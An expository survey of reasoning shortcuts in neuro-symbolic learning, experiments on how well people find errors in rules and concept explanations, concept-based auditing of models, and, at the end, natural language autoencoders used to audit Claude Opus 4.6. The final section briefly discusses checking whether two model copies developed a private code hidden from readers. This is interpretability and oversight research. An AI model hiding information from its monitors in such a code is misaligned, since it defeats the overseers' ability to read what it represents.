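Let *g* be a true combination of concepts and α(*g*) the combination that the network reports for it. The number of shortcuts that assign one definite combination to each situation is

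$$N = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} - 1$$

The sum counts every learnable map that gets all the training answers right, and the −1 removes the intended map. All the designs described above share these shortcuts, because they give the answer that logic requires once the concepts are certain.

A network may also hedge, for example by putting half its probability on "pedestrian" and half on "red light". In 2025 Bortolotti and colleagues proved that ruling out the definite shortcuts also rules out the hedged ones, under certain conditions. If *f* is the network's function from inputs to concepts, *f*\* is the correct one, and *p*\* is the true distribution of answers, then

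$$N = 0 \ \text{ and } \ p_f(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x) \ \Longrightarrow\ f(x) = f^*(x)$$

for practically every input *x* of the kind in the training data. In words, if no definite shortcut exists, any model that fits the answers perfectly has also learned the right concepts.

The theorem assumes that the photograph determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that splitting probability between combinations with *different* answers lowers the model's confidence. DeepProbLog meets the last condition, since a network that splits its probability evenly between "neither" and "pedestrian" gives "stop" a probability of only 0.5.

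If *N* is above zero, even unlimited data of the same kind can't guarantee the right concepts. If *N* is zero, training must still find a model that fits the answers perfectly, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Symmetries in the rules

The rule for the car treats "pedestrian" and "red light" alike, so swapping the two words leaves it unchanged. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace shortcuts to such symmetries. They search for shortcuts with a solver that assigns values to the network's symbols and checks whether more than one assignment fits the rules.

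In their opening example, four symbols stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The outer two must add up to 3, and so must the inner two. The intended assignment is (0, 1, 2, 3), but seven others also fit, including (0, 2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0). No rule connects the outer pair with the inner pair, so the digits within either pair can be swapped independently. Fixing the second symbol as 1 leaves two assignments. (The paper's introduction gives four, but its appendix correctly gives two.) Also fixing the first symbol as 0 leaves only the intended one.

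One check for shortcuts is to exchange two values in the intended assignment and see whether the rules still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut. But a shortcut can exist even if every such exchange breaks a rule. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each digit to be one more than the digit before it, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Exchanging any two values breaks a rule, but shifting all three together round the circle is a symmetry of the rules, so (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy them.

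To find every shortcut, Takemura and colleagues use an answer set program. In their notation, the fact A + B = 5 becomes

```
:- value(a,V1), value(b,V2), V1 + V2 != 5.
```

A line with nothing before ":-" excludes any assignment that meets the conditions after it, in this case any pair that doesn't add up to 5. Another such line excludes the intended assignment, and the solver lists whatever remains. If nothing does, the rules have no shortcut of this kind. The problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but none of the eight benchmark tasks they tried took more than about half a second. Seven of them show the range:

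| Task | Symbols | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if no two symbols may share a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two binary digits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Adding digits from 0 to 4, few pairs | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding even or odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Arithmetic with several equations | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| Scenes with solid objects | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
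| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The solver stopped at 10,000. Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight invented examples for the shapes, solid objects and driving scenes, so the full training data could leave far fewer shortcuts.

These counts also cover only relabellings, in which each symbol stands for one thing wherever it appears. In the car example, each of two detectors could count as "pedestrian" or "red light", which gives four relabellings. The other 23 of the 27 maps are not relabellings. For example, a network that takes the whole photograph as input could report both a pedestrian and a red light whenever there is only a pedestrian, and be right in every other situation. A clean result from the solver is therefore reassuring for a system that reads digits one by one, but much less so for one that processes street scenes.

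Takemura and colleagues also tested a program that removes shortcuts by fixing one symbol at a time. Fixing one or two symbols was enough for the four tasks involving digits, but BDD-OIA needed all 21, which amounts to specifying every concept by hand. The program reportedly failed on two tasks, one with 8 symbols and one with 21. This is puzzling because the program, as published, fixes a new symbol at every step, so it should finish once it has fixed them all.

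### How often networks take shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues say that it is difficult to estimate how common shortcuts are in real applications, though researchers have found them in many benchmarks. Digit accuracy from Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, gives an indication for one small task. They trained networks on four sums, 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, using handwritten digits from a standard collection called MNIST. Since only the digits 0 to 4 were allowed, three assignments fit these sums. They then added more sums and averaged each result over ten training runs:

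| Sums in training | Assignments that fit | DeepProbLog | NeurASP, arithmetic rule | NeurASP, listed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the original four | 3 | 0.2% | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| and 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 | 0.2% | 41.1% | 97.4% |
| and 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 | 0.2% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| and 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 | 0.2% | 99.5% | 99.3% |

Both shortcuts read 0 and 1 correctly and get 2, 3 and 4 all wrong. Zeros and ones make up 41.2% of the MNIST test images of these five digits, so a network that took either shortcut would score about 41%, which matches NeurASP's average. A single run with the intended reading would have raised that average to about 47%, so NeurASP seems to have taken a shortcut in practically every run.

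With the sum 0 + 2 = 2, only the intended assignment fits, but the version of NeurASP with an arithmetic rule stayed at 41.1%. So removing every shortcut from the task was not enough for the model to learn the right concepts.

Takemura and Inoue attribute DeepProbLog's 0.2% to shortcuts, but any network that satisfied 0 + 0 = 0 would have to read zeros correctly, and random guessing would score about 20%. Something else must have gone wrong, either in training or in the experiment. Their own method, which encodes the rules as matrices, rose more gradually from 41.1% to 99.5%. However, its published rules require the images to be a 2 and a 3 whenever the sum is 5, which gives the network more information than the arithmetic does.

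Another of their experiments shows a cruder way to satisfy a rule. They removed all the labels for the digit 6 and supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can obey this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. NeurASP classified 98.8% of the upside-down sixes as something other than 9 and recognised none of the upright sixes. DeepProbLog also recognised none, while a related system, DeepStochLog, recognised 97.7%.

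### Remedies and their costs

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but it may take many labels. Labelling photographs that show only a pedestrian still leaves 9 of the 27 maps for the car, because a sufficiently flexible network can learn those labels and misread the other situations. Also labelling photographs that show only a red light leaves 3, and adding labels for photographs that show both leaves 1. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have more than two million combinations, so nobody could label examples of them all.

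Training on several tasks at once can help without any concept labels. Suppose the network must also give the right answer for an ambulance, which in an emergency stops only for pedestrians. The symbol "pedestrian" must then be right in every situation, which reduces the 27 maps to 4. These 4 differ only in whether the network outputs "red light" when a pedestrian is present.

Some extra tasks remove more shortcuts than others. For the digits A, B and C, adding the products A × B = 6 and A × C = 8 leaves only the intended assignment, since the first allows A to be 2 or 3 and the second allows 2 or 4. Adding instead the fact that A is smaller than B and C leaves three of the six assignments. Marconato and colleagues make the same comparison with other digits and point out that it may not be obvious which extra task would remove every shortcut.

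Prototypes need far fewer labels. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), *Right for the Right Reasons*, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists over a few labelled images of a concept is the concept's prototype. The probability of a concept then depends on the squared distance to its prototype:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d_c^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-d_{c'}^2}}$$

If an image can only be a "2" or a "3", and its squared distance is 1 from the prototype for "2" and 3 from the prototype for "3", the probability of "2" is e^−1/(e^−1 + e^−3), or 0.88. To classify twos as threes, the network would have to place most twos close to the labelled three and far from the labelled two, even though they resemble the labelled two.

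With one labelled example per concept, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for recognising concepts from 4% to 96% on the task with even and odd digits, and from 25% to 94% on one with coloured shapes. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms. The method relies on images of the same concept forming a cluster, which is more plausible for digits than for everything that might count as an obstacle on a road. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on BDD-OIA, but according to Marconato and colleagues, none of the remedies tried there prevents every shortcut.

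An ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task, can at least show when concepts are uncertain. Suppose five networks all predict that a car should stop, but three detect only a pedestrian and two detect only a red light. Their average is 60% pedestrian and 40% red light, which has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two options. A person would know not to trust either explanation, even though all five networks give the same answer. BEARS, a method from 2024, uses this kind of disagreement. If a task has no shortcuts, networks that fit the answers perfectly must agree on the concepts. But agreement doesn't prove the concepts are right, because all five networks may have learned the same shortcut.

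### Proving that the car stops for pedestrians

An auditor might want to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians. Tools for neuro-symbolic verification translate a network and its rules into logic and check such claims. Write *c* for the value of the symbol "pedestrian" and *g* for whether there really is a pedestrian. The tool can prove

$$c = 1 \Rightarrow \text{stop}$$

but the auditor wants to know

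$$g = 1 \Rightarrow \text{stop}$$

The proof follows directly from the line "stop :- pedestrian" and doesn't depend on what the network learned. It holds for all 27 maps, and it would hold even for a network that never reported a pedestrian. To prove the claim about pedestrians, the auditor also needs *g* = 1 ⇒ *c* = 1, which depends entirely on the network.

With the original rule, the car stops for pedestrians under all 27 maps, because a red light has the same effect. The gap becomes dangerous when the rule changes, as it does for the ambulance. The tool can prove that the ambulance never drives on in an emergency while the symbol "pedestrian" is true, and this proof is also valid for every map. But under 15 of the 27 maps, the ambulance would drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian on the road, because the network outputs only "red light".

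A verifier can't prove the missing step, but people can test it. If the network reports a pedestrian in 970 of 1,000 photographs that contain one, the proof applies to those 970 but not to the other 30. The photographs need to show pedestrians both with and without a red light. Under some of the 15 dangerous maps, the network recognises every pedestrian at a red light and misses all others, so testing it only on photographs with red lights would not reveal the error.

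## What people notice when they inspect rules and concepts

People who argue for readable rules usually assume that a person who can read a rule will find its flaws. This seems easy with the rule that birds can fly, but in experiments people have done much worse with rules only a little longer.

Reading a rule can help with several tasks that are easy to confuse. A person who reads the rule that birds fly can predict that the system will conclude that penguins fly. To find the error, they also have to think of penguins and know that they don't fly. To decide how far to rely on the system, they have to judge how often it makes such errors and when to overrule it. Someone can do well at one task and badly at another, so it matters which one an experiment tests.

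### Checking the rules of a robot game

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people find errors. STL is short for signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen and when. (In the full title it also stands for "Surprisingly Tricky Logic".) For example, F[0,20] means "at some point in the first 20 steps":

```
F[0,20](blue is at the flag) AND F[0,20](blue is at home)
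```

Suppose these rules govern the blue team in a game of capture the flag, in which blue has to reach a flag, bring it home and avoid the red team. If blue brings the flag home, it obeys the rules and wins. But blue also obeys the rules if it starts at home, walks to the flag and stays there, which doesn't win the game. A reader who stops checking after finding one winning plan will wrongly think that the rules guarantee a win.

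The example is invented, but the experiment's 62 participants had the same task. Each judged 30 rule sets and chose among three answers: the rules guarantee a win ("valid"), they allow a loss, or no plan can satisfy them. On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

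Participants made most of their mistakes on rule sets that allowed a loss. They got these wrong more often than right, but usually recognised valid ones. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In an audit, this bias would be worse than random mistakes because it leads people to approve rules they should reject.

The rule sets appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Neither did the length or nesting of the rules, although there was a slight trend towards more mistakes on complex ones. All the rule sets were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

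People who were more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 most familiar participants were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong, though with so few people the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Siu and colleagues also describe older studies of computer scientists who had learned the specification language Z. Short courses helped them read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and years of experience best predicted accuracy.

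Siu and colleagues then reanalysed another group's data on students and researchers who knew a related logic. Those participants only had to judge whether a single sequence of events satisfied a rule, and they did better. But they too had more trouble recognising when a sequence broke a rule than when it satisfied one.

In a 2024 follow-up, *Still Tricky Logic*, Isabelle Hurley, Siu and colleagues tried to teach the skill through active practice. Average accuracy was 65%, and neither practice alone nor practice with feedback made a significant difference. Both experiments come from the same MIT laboratory, so an independent replication would be valuable. The experiments were needed because Siu and colleagues had found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described rules in temporal logic as readable or transparent, none of which reported asking anyone other than its authors to read the rules.

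### Rules compared with weighted factors

People find it easier to predict what a system will do, and rules are more clearly useful for that task. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained neural networks to sort wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six measurements for each. They gave 340 people a simpler description of a network: a decision tree, a set of weighted factors, or a mixture of the two. Participants had to predict the network's answer in 40 cases and change one measurement to flip the answer in another 40.

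With a tree, a participant might reason that a wine has more than 11% alcohol, a "vinegar taint" below 0.56 and sulphates above 0.5, so the network will call it "Type 2". With weighted factors, the participant has to work out whether a weighted sum is above zero. In practice, participants estimated the sum or looked only at the factors that seemed largest.

Neither description was better overall:

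| Task | Rules | Weighted factors |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, mushrooms, description visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict, wine, description hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Flip the answer, wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the predictions. Rules did better than weighted factors for mushrooms, probably because a weighted sum fits those data less well and because the tree was slightly smaller. For wine, weighted factors were easier to use from memory. Hiding the tree lowered accuracy by about 15 points for mushrooms and 11 for wine, but hiding the weighted factors had no significant effect. In preliminary interviews, one person recalled a threshold of 0.72 as 0.56. Forgetting the rules matters for someone who has to anticipate a system while working with it, but an auditor can keep them open.

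The low score for flipping the answer may partly reflect a fault in the rules. The descriptions agreed with the networks in 90% of the cases shown, but changing a measurement creates a new case. Suppose the tree puts the sulphate threshold at 0.5, but the network's answer flips only at 0.4. A participant who lowers the sulphates to 0.49 has read the tree correctly but still fails. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated their participants, crossing one of the tree's thresholds worked very badly for wine, which suggests the tree put the thresholds in the wrong places. The same participant might do much better with a system that used the tree itself to produce its answers.

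These results probably overstate how well the general public would do, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed questions about how to read the displays. Earlier comparisons of rules and weights conflict, so the better choice seems to depend on the data and the task.

### Good predictions from the wrong rule

People can predict a system's answers well without knowing how it reaches them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy curves with coloured highlights on the part that a simulated AI had supposedly used. The AI labelled a curve "A" if that part contained a peak and "B" if it contained a valley. Nobody told the participants this rule, but they saw the AI's answers in 20 practice rounds.

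One group of 51 people saw highlights that were always in the right place. Afterward, 23 of them predicted at least 16 of 20 new answers correctly. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two described none. Some may have known more than they could put into words, since peaks in a random-looking curve are awkward to describe. Highlights are also a different kind of explanation from written rules. Still, a researcher who measured only predictions would have credited all 23 with understanding the AI.

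People's sense of understanding was even less reliable. In the group with the least accurate highlights, average accuracy was 52.5%, barely better than guessing, yet 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct highlights.

### Correcting named concepts

A concept bottleneck model gives people named concepts to check before they accept its answer. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether this leads to better decisions. In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in another, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species. Each model displayed six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Each person judged ten items, and the model was correct on eight of them.

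| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts did better than people without help, and slightly better than the model, which was 80% accurate. But in both experiments, their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who saw only the model's answer.

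The concepts did help some people reject a wrong answer. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw its answer along with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. The bird experiment found no significant difference of this kind.

Bogani and colleagues also recorded which concepts people changed. In the email experiment, people changed 22% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 9% of those that it had got right. For birds, the figures were 33% and 5%. To see what this means, suppose that 20 out of every 100 concepts are wrong. With emails, people would correct about four of the 20 and spoil about seven of the 80 correct ones. With birds, they would correct about seven and spoil four. (Some changes may have been experiments to see how the model would react.)

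For the birds, people were right 88% of the time when they changed concepts and 79% when they didn't, while for emails the two rates were practically equal. This could be because a white throat is visible in a photograph, but whether an email has an "operational tone" is a matter of judgment.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). However, the people who chose to use the feature may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues point out that the same exclusion made no such difference for emails, so carefulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

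Experts did not clearly benefit either. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each examined ten photographs of either melanoma or a harmless growth. The model displayed 22 clinical concepts and was right about seven of the ten photographs. Seven of the doctors made a total of 93 changes to the concepts, but only 14 of these changed the model's diagnosis. Doctors who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%. With only 12 doctors, the study could easily have missed a useful improvement.

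In a second experiment by Furby and colleagues, 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a model. One version of the model chose the best move 98.9% of the time in tests, and the other 81.3%. Showing players the model's concepts made them more accurate, though the effect was only just significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). Letting players correct the concepts did not significantly improve their accuracy further, and it made them agree with the model more often.

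When the doctors left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 81.8% of the time, although it was right about only 70% of the photographs. A perfect diagnostician would have agreed with it 70% of the time, so the doctors probably accepted some of its mistakes. When they changed a concept, they had agreed with the original diagnosis in 65.6% of cases. Furby and colleagues conclude that making changes helps people trust the model about as much as it deserves, but the doctors may have made changes because they already disagreed with the diagnosis. Bogani and colleagues add that no doctors worked without the model or with its diagnosis alone, so the experiment can't show what the concepts contributed.

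### Generalisations, mistakes and backgrounds

Researchers can also explain a network's concept by showing other pictures that activate it in a similar way. A person inspecting these pictures has to work out what they have in common and whether the network should rely on it.

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested this with 33 people and a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. After each judgment, participants saw five pictures that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised, and they rated its performance from 0 to 100. For a photograph of somebody walking on the tracks, the five pictures could show any of the following (the ratings are averages over all the photographs):

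| The five pictures show people | Type | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| walking on tracks | exact match | 62.8 |
| doing various things on tracks | useful generalisation | 54.8 |
| standing on tracks | wrong action | 56.6 |
| walking in various places | wrong position | 39.9 |
| wearing blue jeans | irrelevant | 31.9 |

Participants reacted strongly when the pictures were no longer connected with the tracks. But they rated a useful generalisation no higher than a consistent mistake about the action. An AI that treats anyone on the tracks as being in danger should handle new situations better than one that has learned only about people who walk there. Participants either didn't notice this advantage or didn't value it. When they described what the pictures in these two groups had in common, only about a third of their descriptions included an action, so many of them may have paid attention only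 to the tracks.

Whether participants agreed with the AI's verdict affected their ratings at least as much as its concepts did. They gave an AI with irrelevant pictures 44 points on average when they agreed that a scene was dangerous, but gave an AI with exactly matching pictures only 41 when they disagreed with that verdict. This wasn't a mistake, because the instructions let them weigh the verdict and the pictures as they liked. But it suggests that people may overlook a reasoning shortcut, in which wrong concepts lead to right answers.

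In a later experiment, reported in *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) gave people a more obvious warning sign. They varied whether the pictures matched the original scene in the person's distance from the tracks, direction, action and background. If all the pictures share a background, the AI may depend on it and fail in other places. The 59 participants had watched an instruction video explaining that too much similarity raises doubts about whether an AI will recognise new images.

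Participants rated the AI higher when the pictures kept the same distance (60.1 compared with 48.5), and likewise for direction and action. Ratings did not differ significantly between the same background (55.0) and varied backgrounds (53.6). Forty people showed no clear preference, 14 preferred the same background, and five preferred varied ones. However, Müller and Klausing asked how well the AI had done its job, not which features it had used, so some participants may have noticed the repeated background without lowering their rating.

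### Lipton and Rudin

Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that no type of model is interpretable by nature. One test he considered is whether a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. By this test, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output needs six multiplications and a few additions, whereas a list of 1,000 rules may take 1,000 checks.

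The experiments support Lipton's general point that a readable form guarantees very little. They hardly test his claim about length, because nobody asked participants to compare a long rule list with a small network. Siu and colleagues' longest rule set had 49 symbols, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between trees with two and three levels. In one respect the results are more discouraging than Lipton's argument, since people failed with rules that fit on a few lines.

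Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She reasoned that if an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, nobody would need the opaque model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and the person reading it usually can't tell which. Rudin also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate. One of her examples is a list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used by American courts.

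The wine experiment fits Rudin's worry about explanations, because people could apply the tree correctly and still be wrong about the network. Siu and colleagues' results don't refute her, because a person who overlooks an error in the rules a system really uses can look again or ask somebody else to. But people may still miss errors in an interpretable model. In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, the final step was a weighted sum of six concepts, all visible on the screen, and people left at least two thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged.

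### Why people miss errors

The rules and concept lists were short, so length can't explain most of these failures, though it could become the main obstacle in something as large as SNOMED CT. Notation explains some of the failures. Participants complained about unfamiliar symbols, and trees were harder to remember than weights, but translating formulas into English did not make people significantly better at finding errors.

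The more common problem seems to be that people don't know what to look for. A reader has to search for a plan that loses in order to reject a set of rules for capture the flag, and a participant has to imagine the AI in another place to become suspicious of a repeated background. People did better when what they had to check was specific and visible, such as a bird's white throat. A general warning was apparently not enough, since Müller and Klausing's participants had heard one.

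This suggests giving people a more specific task. Siu and colleagues propose asking them to choose the valid rule set from several, so that they aren't tempted to approve whatever they are shown. They also propose showing people examples of what a system would do under the rules, and learning from the training of auditors and quality inspectors, who practise finding ways rules can fail.

Software could supply the examples. In a small grid game, a program can search all the plans that obey the rules and display one that loses. The reader then only has to recognise a loss, which is far easier than imagining one. But somebody must first define what counts as losing, so the program would not have helped with an omission nobody had thought of.

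None of these experiments tested trained auditors who had such software and enough time. The participants were mostly members of the public or students who worked for about an hour and lost at most a small bonus if they overlooked something. The auditors who found diabetes among the diseases of the abdomen in SNOMED CT worked for months with the help of a reasoner, but nobody knows how many errors they missed. An experiment could measure this by planting errors in a large set of rules, giving some auditors the software and others only the text, and counting the errors each group finds and the correct rules it rejects.

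## What explicit concepts add to an audit

An auditor can write a rule about what a neural network has learned, use a program to derive test cases from it, and run them through the network. This helps because people who read a rule often fail to think of a case that would break it. The rule is a hypothesis about the network, so it is useful even if the network stores nothing like it.

To show that a model has learned a concept and relies on it, an audit has to answer four questions:

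1. Which inputs trigger the concept?
2. Which similar inputs does the concept exclude?
3. Does the model use the concept to reach its answers?
4. What else affects those answers that the auditor has no name for?

### A loan model and "stable income"

Suppose a bank assesses loan applications with a concept bottleneck model, and one of the model's named concepts is "stable income". An auditor who wants to know what the model has learned under that name writes down what it ought to mean:

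```
stable(X) :- paid_12_months(X), not ab(X).
ab(X)     :- self_employed(X), not profit_2_years(X).
```

People have a stable income if they received income in each of the last 12 months. Self-employed people also need two years of profits.

For each condition, the auditor writes a pair of cases that differ only in that condition, such as an employee with 12 months of pay and one with three. The auditor also suspects that the model has learned to recognise postcodes instead of stable incomes, since people with stable incomes tend to live in wealthier areas. This would resemble a reasoning shortcut, in which a symbol is attached to the wrong thing. The test cases therefore combine stable incomes with poor areas and unstable incomes with wealthy ones.

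Besides the postcode hypothesis, the model might ignore the exception, or it might treat all self-employed people as unstable. The table gives the result that the auditor's rule predicts for each case, and the rival hypotheses that this result would refute:

| Test case | Predicted result | Rivals refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Employee, 12 months of pay, poor area | stable | postcode |
| Employee, 3 months of pay, wealthy area | not stable | postcode |
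| Self-employed, 12 months of income, one year of profit, wealthy area | not stable | postcode; exception ignored |
| Self-employed, 12 months of income, two years of profit, poor area | stable | postcode; all self-employed unstable |

The opposite result in any row counts against the auditor's rule.

An ordinary sample of applications would barely distinguish these hypotheses. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants have a stable income, and 450 of those 500 live in wealthy areas, compared with 50 of the other 500. A model that used only postcode would agree with the rule on 900 applicants. If the auditor makes all four combinations of income and area equally common, that model's agreement with the rule falls to 50%. Similarly, if only 20 of the original 1,000 applicants fall under the exception, a model that ignored it would still be correct for 98% of applicants.

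An auditor can test whether the model uses a concept by intervening on its predicted value, for example by changing "not stable" to "stable". If no decisions change, the model predicts the concept but does not use it in its decisions.

The auditor can't use the rule to generate tests for influences it doesn't mention, such as the time of day someone applied. But the auditor can look for pairs of applications that have the same concept values, rounded to yes or no, and different decisions. Such a pair shows that something other than these rounded values affects the decision, but doesn't identify it.

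When a prediction fails, the auditor's rule may be wrong. For example, the model might count a nurse who took a month of unpaid leave as having a stable income, and most loan officers might agree. The auditor can then add an exception and test the revised rule on new cases. However, an auditor who keeps adjusting the rule to fit the model ends up with a description of how the model behaves, and still has to decide whether the bank should lend on that basis.

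### Searching for cases that break a rule

The auditor chose which facts to vary in the table, but a program can search more widely. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose such a search for image classifiers. They build on adversarial attacks, which look for tiny changes to an input that alter the model's answer. An ordinary attack on a photograph of a stop sign succeeds once the classifier no longer outputs "stop sign". Their version has to break a rule:

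$$\text{red} \land \text{octagonal} \Rightarrow \text{stop sign}$$

The classifier has no outputs for "red" and "octagonal", so they add probes to its hidden layers. The search also needs to measure how close it is to breaking the rule, and for this they use fuzzy logic. With one common choice of formula, the rule's degree of truth is

$$1 - \text{red} \times \text{octagonal} \times (1 - \text{stop sign})$$

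If the three scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the rule is true to degree 0.96. If a change to the image lowers only the "stop sign" score to 0.1, the degree falls to 0.35, so the rule is mostly false. If the change also lowers "red" to 0.1, the degree rises back to 0.93, because the rule applies only to red signs. The search therefore looks for images on which the classifier's answer conflicts with the concepts in its hidden layers, and passes over changes that only hide the evidence for a stop sign.

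Another rule, that anything not octagonal is not a stop sign, can expose errors that ordinary attacks miss. The classifier might break this rule by still outputting "stop sign" for an altered image in which the probe no longer detects an octagon. In an ordinary attack, that image would count as a failed attempt because the classifier's answer did not change.

Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that every output that breaks the stop-sign rule would also count as a success for an ordinary attack, but not the reverse. They expect this to make the search more efficient, though the smaller set of outputs could also be harder to find. The paper contains plans for experiments but no results. When the rule is broken, the classifier may have missed a stop sign, or the probe may have wrongly detected red in a sign that the change had turned grey. An auditor of the loan model would have less trouble with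 this, because each application records whether the person is self-employed, so no probe is needed to detect it.

### Hiding parts of a picture

Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, tested whether concept scores depend on the right parts of an image. They used 40 photographs of retinas, ten from each of four public collections, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The scores came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and from Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, which answered a fixed question about the concepts.

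They divided each photograph into about seven regions, blacked out 50 different combinations of them, and recorded how much each score changed. A program then learned to predict these changes from the list of blacked-out regions. Its predictions accounted for 85% of the variation for MedSAM and 51% for Qwen.

A score can be predictable and still depend on the wrong regions. For MedSAM's lesion scores, the predictions accounted for 84% to 89% of the variation, but the regions that mattered most in those predictions matched the actual lesions worse than chance in all four collections (AUC of 18% to 37%). Mollapour and colleagues point out that lesions are small and scattered, but that would better explain an AUC near 50%, the chance level, than one far below it. The result is also hard to reconcile with their finding that hiding more of the lesions tended to change the lesion score more (correlations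 of 0.45 to 0.66).

They also stamped a date on the photographs, which should make no difference. Qwen's lesion explanations stayed almost identical, with an overlap of 0.98 to 1. However, a system that gave every photograph the same lesion score would also pass this test, and hiding lesions had only a weak effect on Qwen's lesion scores (correlations of 0.18 to 0.43, none statistically significant). Qwen's vessel scores are more convincing because hiding vessels changed them in all four collections (correlations of 0.57 to 0.70, all significant).

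The test used only ten photographs per collection, and real retinas don't have black patches. The method also tests only what changes a concept's score, so it can't show whether a diagnosis depends on the concept. Mollapour and colleagues also wanted to include Gemini, but the stream of altered images seems to have triggered Google's usage restrictions. Other outside auditors could face the same restrictions.

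### Turning activations into text and back

All of these tests need a list of concepts in advance. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method that doesn't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the language model they want to study:

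1. They run a text through the original model and record one layer's activations at one word.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives these numbers in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about them.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the numbers.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the reproduction more accurate.

Where a sparse autoencoder uses a fixed list of latents, this method uses English. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

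$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here *h* stands for the activations, *ĥ* for the reconstruction and *h̄* for the average activations. A reconstruction that always equals the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The autoencoders in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The text can score well without being true or even readable. The researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by another Claude model, so that its text would start out readable. They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

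### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the verbaliser's text referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the question. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and found such examples in the training data.

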